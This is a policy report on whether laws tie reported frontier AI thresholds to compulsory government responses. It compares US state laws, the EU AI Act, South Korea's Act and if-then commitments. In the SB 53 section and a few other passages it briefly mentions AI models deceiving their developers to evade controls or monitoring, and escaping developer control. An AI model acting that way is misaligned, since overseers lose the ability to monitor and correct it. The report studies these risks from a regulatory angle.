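# Tying Government Responses to Reported Frontier AI Thresholds

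## What a binding link between a report and a response is

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and a model that can find software flaws for its owner can also find them for a thief. Governments have responded mainly by demanding information. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 computing operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that the US federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. The bills in Congress that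 would make audits, testing or shutdowns compulsory have not become law.

Under almost every law in force in December 2026, when a company reports that its model has crossed a threshold, the government may act on the report but is not required to respond in any particular way.

A binding link is a rule, written before the event, that connects a reported value to a response. One form is the if-then commitment, under which measure Y must be in place if a model can do X. AI companies have voluntarily made many of these commitments in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), these commitments are attractive because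 they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. A tripwire statute would write such a link into law. Once a developer reported a certain value, a set consequence would follow without any further decision.

### The parts of a link

US land agencies wrote rules tying responses to thresholds well before anyone proposed them for AI. At the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming, the Bureau of Land Management committed to choosing from a prepared list of measures, such as buying out leases or improving habitat, if the local mule deer population fell by 15 per cent. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) collects this case and several others.

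The size of the herd is the trigger variable, the quantity or event on which the rule depends. The 15 per cent fall is the threshold, and the list of measures is the response. The other two parts are somebody who counts the deer and reports the number, and somebody who receives the report and has the power to act on it. Schultz and Nie found that disputes centred on who pays for the monitoring, who carries it out and who checks its quality.

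An AI rule needs the same parts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists what the drafter of an incident-reporting system must specify: the events, the information about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The recipient need not be the one who responds. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, distinguishes finding a risk from acting on it, and splits the work among finders, a coordinator who sorts the reports, and working groups of defenders who deal with them. In the United States, he would have the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security take in the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, assess them. Neither has a mandate today to compel incident reports or enforce anything, as he concedes, and a precise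 threshold does little good if nobody who receives the reports has any authority.

### What developers report

Training compute is the total number of operations that a computer performs in training a model. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would therefore need roughly a thousand such chips for a year to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand to reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The company that rents out the chips can also check it. Compute is a crude measure of danger, however, and may be getting cruder. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because later refinement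 usually used only around 1 per cent as much compute. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 capability gains were coming increasingly from that later refinement.

Capability tests measure something closer to what people fear. Developers test whether a model can, for instance, exploit unknown software flaws, and compare the results with levels in their own frameworks, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. A bill introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Test results come late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it, and Bommasani and colleagues leave open which tests are reliable enough to base a rule on.

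Incidents are events that have already happened, such as the theft of a model or a break-in that a model carried out. Their appeal is that nobody has to forecast anything, but the harm may come before the report. Much depends on how an incident is defined. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a short, narrowly defined list of harms, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes covered events so broadly that the useful reports got lost among the rest.

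Revenue and spending describe the company rather than its models. A proposed amendment to New York's law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Auditors know how to check such a figure, and the threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. But spending is poor evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size because small developers can build influential and risky models, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

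### Coverage and response

A coverage threshold determines which developers or models a law applies to, while a response threshold is meant to trigger a government action. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a coverage threshold. A developer who crosses it must test the model, report serious incidents and secure its systems, but crossing it does not delay the model's release or require an official to judge whether the model is safe.

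People easily confuse thresholds that trigger a response with thresholds that decide whom a law covers, because the same number can serve as either. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung separate a threshold's metric (what it measures) from its function (what it is for). Companies tie their safeguards to capability, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), while regulators have used compute as a stand-in. But a legislature could instead forbid training above some level of compute, making compute a response threshold, or use test results only to decide whom a law covers.

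The objection that compute is a poor guide to danger is serious when compute is used to stop models, but much weaker when it is used as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler defend only the second use; in their view, compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. Mistakes have different consequences in the two uses. If a harmless model crosses a coverage threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. If it crosses a response threshold, a useful model can be kept off the market. Missing a dangerous model is bad at either threshold, but if a model escapes coverage, its developer may never file the reports on which a response would depend.

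Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, though nobody had introduced it by early November 2026. The draft contains both a coverage line and a response line. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the coverage line from the policy framework behind the draft. A developer of very large models falls under the rules if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the response line, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Both lines use a $1 billion figure, so a reference to the bill's "$1 billion threshold" could mean either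 research spending or damage.

### Five degrees of binding

Links also differ in how much they leave to choice once a report arrives.

1. Report only. The developer must report, and nobody has to do anything about it.
2. Discretionary power. An official may act on the report, or may leave it alone.
3. Automatic review. An official must examine the report and decide by a deadline, with the outcome left open.
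4. Automatic duty on the developer. The developer must take a set step, whether or not an official has looked at the report.
5. Automatic restriction on the model. The developer may not release the model, or may not use it in some way, until the restriction ends.

Only laws of the last two degrees are tripwire statutes.

The following case and its deadlines are invented. On Monday 1 March 2027, a developer tells a national agency that its newest model has reached the highest cyber-risk level in the company's own safety framework, which is reserved for models that can break into well-defended networks without human help. The developer plans to release the model on 1 April.

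Under a report-only law, the developer has met its obligations by the evening of 1 March. The agency keeps the report and perhaps counts it in an annual summary, and the developer releases the model on 1 April. The report still has some value. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's law as a way of generating evidence for later policy, and officials who read the report may draft a better law next year. But a report-only law gives them no power to stop this release.

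With a discretionary power, the agency's director may order further tests or seek to delay the release, but no deadline requires her to do either. A vacancy in her post or a call from a minister could mean that nothing is done before April. Anthropic's draft bill would create this kind of power, since the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model but would not have to.

An automatic review would oblige the agency to open a file by 8 March and publish a reasoned decision by 31 March. The agency could lawfully decide to take no action, but it would have to publish that decision. Similarly, bank regulators can make banks hold extra capital during credit booms, and their public reference point is the gap between the ratio of credit to national income and its usual level. According to Mehta, officials must respond publicly to this figure but keep the final say on the amount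 of extra capital. The drafter of a review must also specify what happens if the agency misses the 31 March deadline, and for an agency short of staff that clause may matter more than the deadline itself.

An automatic duty applies without any action by the agency. The developer must file a plan for preventing misuse by 15 March and have an outside evaluator test the model before release. If it does both, it may release the model on 1 April. The U.S. Code's *Supervisory actions applicable to significantly undercapitalized regulated entities* similarly requires a large housing-finance company whose capital falls into that class to submit a plan to restore it, and to carry out the plan once the regulator approves.

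An automatic restriction cancels the April date as soon as the report arrives. The developer may not offer the model outside the company, and it must now persuade the agency to lift the ban, whereas before the agency had to justify imposing one. Similarly, the housing-finance firm may not pay out capital if the payment would drop it into the lowest class. For AI, the bill of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in committee in the autumn of 2026, comes close to an automatic restriction. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that qualifying models would need government approval before deployment. A restriction can also expire by itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors.

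A more binding response is not necessarily a more severe one. A duty to file a two-page form is more binding than a discretionary power to shut down a data centre, but less severe. A statute also doesn't have to keep to one degree. In FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019), a manual from the agency that insures American bank deposits, the restrictions on a bank grow more severe as its capital falls.

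The invented report has a weakness that a higher degree of binding makes worse. The developer defined the level and ran the tests, so the more serious the consequences of a finding, the more reason it has not to make one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), on military AI, raises the same objection to a duty that starts with a government's own internal finding, because the executive can simply decline to make it. It proposes attaching the duty to the decision to deploy, since no system can go into use without one. For the invented developer, that would mean filing test results before any release, whatever they showed. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from an earlier New York AI rule, under which companies judged for themselves whether the rule covered them, and many concluded that it did not.

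### Who is bound

A rule may bind the company, the regulator or the legislature, and each has its own way out.

A company can change a rule it wrote itself. Safety frameworks contain firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), but Anthropic has also kept the option to lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. A statute takes away that option, provided that someone can check the company's reports and punish a breach.

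Regulators dislike being bound by automatic reviews. Schultz and Nie call the pursuit of discretion one of the most universal biases agencies share. A duty on an agency therefore needs an outsider who can enforce it, usually in court. In a dispute over salmon in California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, a judge approved the government's plan because its monitoring, triggers and protective measures were legally enforceable. If nobody can sue the agency in the invented case, 31 March is a target rather than a binding date.

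Legislatures are the hardest to bind because the next majority can repeal this one's laws by ordinary vote. Legislators can still set themselves a procedure, for example by requiring the agency to send the developer's report to a committee within a week and the committee to hold a hearing by 15 April. No one can fine them for missing that date, and even if the hearing took place on time, the model would already have been on sale for two weeks unless another rule had delayed its release.

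## What enacted laws do with a reported threshold, and why they stop there

A legislature that set itself a hearing date would be doing something new in AI law. The frontier AI statutes enacted by December 2026 set many firm dates, but nearly all of them bind companies.

### The template the states share

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines in March 2026, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats all three as versions of one template.

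Each law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only a few models certainly exceed the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Those counts rest on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because developers seldom publish their models' operation counts.

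### California

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what mitigations it then applies. Each company sets its own capability thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

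The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to disclose information in several ways. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must post a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

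No clause requires a developer to notify the state when a model crosses one of the company's own thresholds. The hypothetical developer whose model reached the highest cyber-risk level on 1 March would not have to notify California that day. It would post a summary of the result on its website on 1 April, when the model went on sale. The state might learn of the result earlier if it belonged in a quarterly summary on internal use, but the developer sets the schedule for those summaries.

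The definition of a critical safety incident further narrows what developers must report. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The same condition applies to a loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the harm has happened. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a hospital's network and copied patient files without hurting anyone would probably fall outside all four categories.

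Once an incident report arrives, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" it. The office "may transmit" it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Each year from 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised summary of incidents, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Neither task leads to a decision about a particular model, and nothing in SB 53 authorises an official to delay or restrict a model.

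SB 53 does contain a binding link between a test result and a response, but the developer writes it. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and if it doesn't, the Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the invented developer has promised in its framework not to release a model at the highest cyber level until outside experts have tested its safeguards. That if-then commitment now has legal force in California, so releasing the model on 1 April without the tests would be a violation.

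The company can also rewrite its commitment. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so it could weaken the commitment in late March and not explain why until late April. The $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the law's revenue threshold.

### New York

From 1 January 2027, developers will send New York incident reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, a shorter deadline than California's. New York uses the same definition of an incident as California.

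The office's role is also much the same. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the act, requires the office to review incident reports and lets it pass them to other government bodies. The office must "consider" sending them to the Attorney General, who may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The listed violations are missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the office can also make rules, so its demands on developers may grow.

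The California and New York legislatures described the purpose of incident reports in nearly the same sentence. California wrote that reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, while New York wrote that the government can "monitor effectively", which is closer to what both laws provide.

New York has one automatic restriction of the fifth degree. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer could therefore lose the right to operate in New York because its statement is out of date. A developer that meets both requirements could still release a model that its own tests had placed at the highest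 level of danger, provided that its own framework allowed the release.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both must review the reports, and either may pass them on. From 1 January 2027, large developers also need a current disclosure statement, as in New York, and the agency may charge $1,000 for each day without one.

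Illinois stands apart by also requiring an audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, describes any material departure from the law's requirements and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

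The audit makes it harder for the developer to falsify its account of its own conduct. It checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not test whether the model is dangerous. A bad audit does not automatically trigger a response, and the Attorney General can choose whether to sue over the underlying breach.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission far more power than any American state has. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the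 arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model keeps its classification.

The classification automatically requires the developer to test the model, report incidents, secure systems and reduce the model's risks. The Act describes these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European definition would therefore cover the hospital break-in, which the American definition probably does not.

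The Commission can still classify a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. After an alert, Article 90 allows but does not oblige the Commission to use its investigative powers.

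Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Through its AI Office it may demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through appointed experts, with access to the model and its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it may request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

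The hypothetical developer would have notified the Commission months earlier, when it learned how much compute its training would need. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. An official who read in that report that the model could break into well-defended networks could open an evaluation, which could eventually lead to a recall. The official could also file the report and do nothing more, because the Act sets no deadline for deciding.

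### South Korea, and the American order that came first

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree. The first decree set this threshold at 10^26 operations and added conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and handle safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology).

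The minister must publish guidance on how to carry out these duties, and may investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. Only a company that defies such an order risks a fine, of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. These powers are meant for companies that break the Act, and a company that has carefully assessed a dangerous model and sent in the results on time may not have broken it.

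The 10^26-operation threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models above that threshold, or above 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to report.

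The order set no consequence for any answer. If a company had reported that its model gave expert help in making a nerve agent, the reporting provisions would have required nothing further of the Commerce Department. The legal basis may explain this, although that is an inference. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry, and had no law from Congress on AI models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but CSIS notes that most state bills still take their compute threshold from it.

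### Where the laws fall on the scale

| Law | What the government receives | What officials must do | What officials may do | Degree of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Review incident reports; summarise them yearly | Pass reports on; sue over breaches | 1 for the state; 4 for the developer's own framework |
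| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a disclosure statement | Review incident reports; summarise them yearly from 2028 | Pass reports on; make rules; sue over breaches | 1 for the state; 4 for the developer's own framework; 5 for a missing disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from 2027 and 2028) | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report | Review incident reports; summarise them yearly from 2029 | Pass reports on; sue over breaches | As in New York, with a yearly audit as a further duty of degree 4 |
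| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations; serious incidents | Rule on claims to be an exception; publish a list of systemic-risk models | Evaluate; request mitigation, restriction or recall; fine | 4 for the developer; 2 for the Commission |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of risk management above 10^26 operations | Publish guidance | Investigate; order a breach to stop | 4 for the developer; 2 for the minister |
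| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Training activities, security measures and red-team results above 10^26 operations | Collect the reports | Nothing specific to a report | 1 |

The "shall review" wording in the state laws resembles an automatic review, the third degree, but the laws set no deadline and don't require a decision. An official has to read the incident report, and the public will see at most an anonymous entry in a yearly summary.

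Every entry of the fourth or fifth degree binds developers. In Europe and South Korea the trigger is mainly compute, so a harmless model and a dangerous one trained with the same amount of compute bring the same general duties, although what a developer must do to reduce risk will differ. In the American states the audit and the disclosure statement depend on the developer's size. Only the company's own framework ties a specific safeguard to a test result, and the company chooses the test, the threshold and the safeguard.

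These laws leave regulators' responses to their discretion. The first and second degrees still differ greatly. A European official who is worried by a report can lawfully pursue a recall, while a Californian official with the same report can forward it to someone else. But none of these laws requires an official to decide by a set date whether a reported capability calls for action.

### Why the lawmakers stopped there

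#### The veto of SB 1047

California came closest to a stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

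Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated the rules on coverage. The Attorney General could have sought a court order. A developer whose model caused harm or threatened public safety could have faced a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

Even SB 1047's ban on release depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable", so the bill was not strictly a tripwire statute. The developer would have judged the risk first and a court might have done so later, but no reported number would have settled the question. The compute figure only determined which models the bill covered.

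Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting or handle sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards even on basic functions. He wrote that any regulation had to be based on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

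These are mostly objections to the trigger variable. In the same message, Newsom called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable penalties for bad actors. Yet the law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold he had criticised, added a revenue threshold that excludes smaller companies, and dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on release and the board. His published reasons therefore explain the veto better than they explain the later law. CSIS reports that SB 1047 met strong industry pushback. It is reasonable to suspect that this influenced Newsom, but he did not give it as a reason in his message.

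#### What SB 53 lost

The record is more direct for SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. SB 53 started out narrower because Wiener built it on the transparency recommendations of the working group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists a series of later cuts and explains that they were meant to answer the bill's opponents. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it, while Anthropic supported it.

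Several of the cuts removed provisions that could have tied reports more closely to government responses. They eliminated independent audits and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they had caused harm, so the theft of a model's weights is not reportable in itself. Risk assessments of internal use went to the state in summaries withheld from the public. The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new bill to adopt them.

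A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to undergo yearly audits, but only from 2030. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The audit requirement was thus postponed for lack of qualified people, and later dropped because of opponents' concerns.

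#### New York's rewrite

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of it. S. 8828 then repealed the whole article, including the ban.

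Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a plausible complaint against a word such as "unreasonable", which gives a developer little idea in advance of what it may release. A more precise rule, such as one that named a test and a score, would also have addressed the complaint, but Hochul and the legislature chose California's text.

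According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that saved a few provisions. CSIS adds that a requirement to use outside evaluators met fierce opposition and was dropped before the bill became law.

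#### The pattern across bills

From these cases and others, CSIS concludes that the heaviest regulatory approaches failed to gain traction, while moderate ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Its clearest example is SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains. The pattern rests on few cases, since only three of the six state bills CSIS compares had become law by the middle of 2026, counting Illinois. The comparison also can't show whether the pattern came from lawmakers' own doubts or from the companies' influence, since either would favor a bill that copies industry practice.

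Illinois enacted a compulsory audit, the same kind of provision that California and New York had dropped within the previous year. Stronger duties on developers can evidently pass, but the Illinois legislature left the state's own response as open as California and New York did.

European lawmakers were similarly reluctant. EU member governments hesitated to put any duties on developers of frontier models, according to CSIS, and the negotiators never considered a compulsory shutdown. The final text describes the developers' duties broadly because generative AI was so new, and leaves the specifics to the Code of Practice. These reasons for the vague duties are documented, but there is no comparable explanation for the word "may" in the Commission's powers. Regulators commonly have discretion over when to investigate and what remedy to demand, and the drafters may have followed that practice.

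#### Staff and tests

A government can meet a duty to decide within a month only if it has people who can judge the evidence in that time. California gave incident reports to an office that usually deals with earthquakes and wildfires. New York had to create an office, and both New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation but excuses a developer that cannot find adequate experts. Bommasani and colleagues also left unresolved which tests are reliable enough to support a rule, and an official without a trusted test has little basis for a quick decision.

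Lawmakers openly cited the shortage of auditors. The same shortage may also be why they did not require officials to make a decision when a threshold is reported, but this is an inference from the institutions they chose. The inference is fairly strong for California, where the receiving office had no evident expertise in AI, and weaker for the EU, where the Commission set up a dedicated AI Office.

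#### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI since 2025. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December 2025 the president signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. As Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Government Technology reported that states that ignored the order risked losing broadband money Congress had already approved.

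Fear of federal pressure is a shaky explanation for why the state laws place no duties on officials. SB 53 became law more than two months before the December order, so only the earlier threats could have shaped it. Hochul's published reason concerned the drafting of the bill. Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws after the order.

The state texts show that their drafters expected a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three laws let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal rules that officials have designated.

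A federal law might not bind the government any more than the state laws do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which Congress has not enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and bring most of their template into federal law. Developers would report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, and licensed auditors would examine the largest developers every six months. The centre's director could order an additional audit after an incident but, as the Forum describes the draft, would not have to.

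The White House considered a compulsory scheme before adopting a voluntary one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Afterwards Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order that would require models with serious security implications to be proven safe before release. That would have been close to the fifth degree. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, instead lets companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models, and it leaves the consequences of a worrying test result to officials. CSIS describes the administration as hesitating between the two approaches. It does not establish why the administration chose the voluntary one, though the choice fits its wider preference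 for light regulation.

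## The case for fixing the response in advance

Hassett's idea of proof before release followed a more carefully argued one. Since 2023, a group of AI researchers and policy analysts has maintained that companies and governments should decide what to do about a dangerous model before one exists.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, an American policy analyst, worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the idea behind companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks between late 2023 and mid-2024. The practice is slightly older than the term "if-then commitment", which probably comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers first posted in autumn 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper called for governments to be ready for sudden breakthroughs even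 though experts disagreed about when to expect them. It proposed policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain capabilities, with strict requirements that would take effect if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. Governments would need the power to license the most capable systems and to halt their development. Until such rules existed, companies were to publish if-then commitments and let independent experts examine them.

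The short *Science* paper does not define any capability precisely enough for a statute. Karnofsky supplied much of the missing detail in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in September and December 2024. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### From a dangerous capability to a halt

Karnofsky's worked example in the September paper starts from the fact that few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to everyone with access to the model.

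The tripwire in the example is a model whose coaching could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes the amateur as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and says a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 per cent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a comparison.

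Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has this capability, because it would mean asking amateurs to release a real weapon. Karnofsky therefore starts from that experiment and derives tests that people could run. Volunteers, some with the model's help and some without, could attempt laboratory tasks as hard as the steps of weapon-making, using a harmless pathogen. A human expert could also play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over a chat service, and test designers could turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The easiest tests to run just ask the model about chemistry and biology, and most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

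A model that fails an easy-to-run test is probably far from the tripwire, since making a weapon is much harder than answering questions about one. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer that requires the developer to act once tests suggest the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed. The response threshold is then a test result somewhat short of the capability people fear. Widening the buffer reduces missed alarms but causes more false ones.

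Near the tripwire, the developer needs two safeguards. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting weapons advice from it. It must also store the model's weights securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who stole the weights could undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Expert testers check the first safeguard by trying to extract the advice, and the developer passes only if they fail. For the second, the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

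A developer that lacks either safeguard may not release the model, or even store it, until the safeguard is in place. Taken literally, this rule would force a company to delete a finished model it could not protect. Karnofsky expects a company to avoid that position by pausing development when the warning signs appear.
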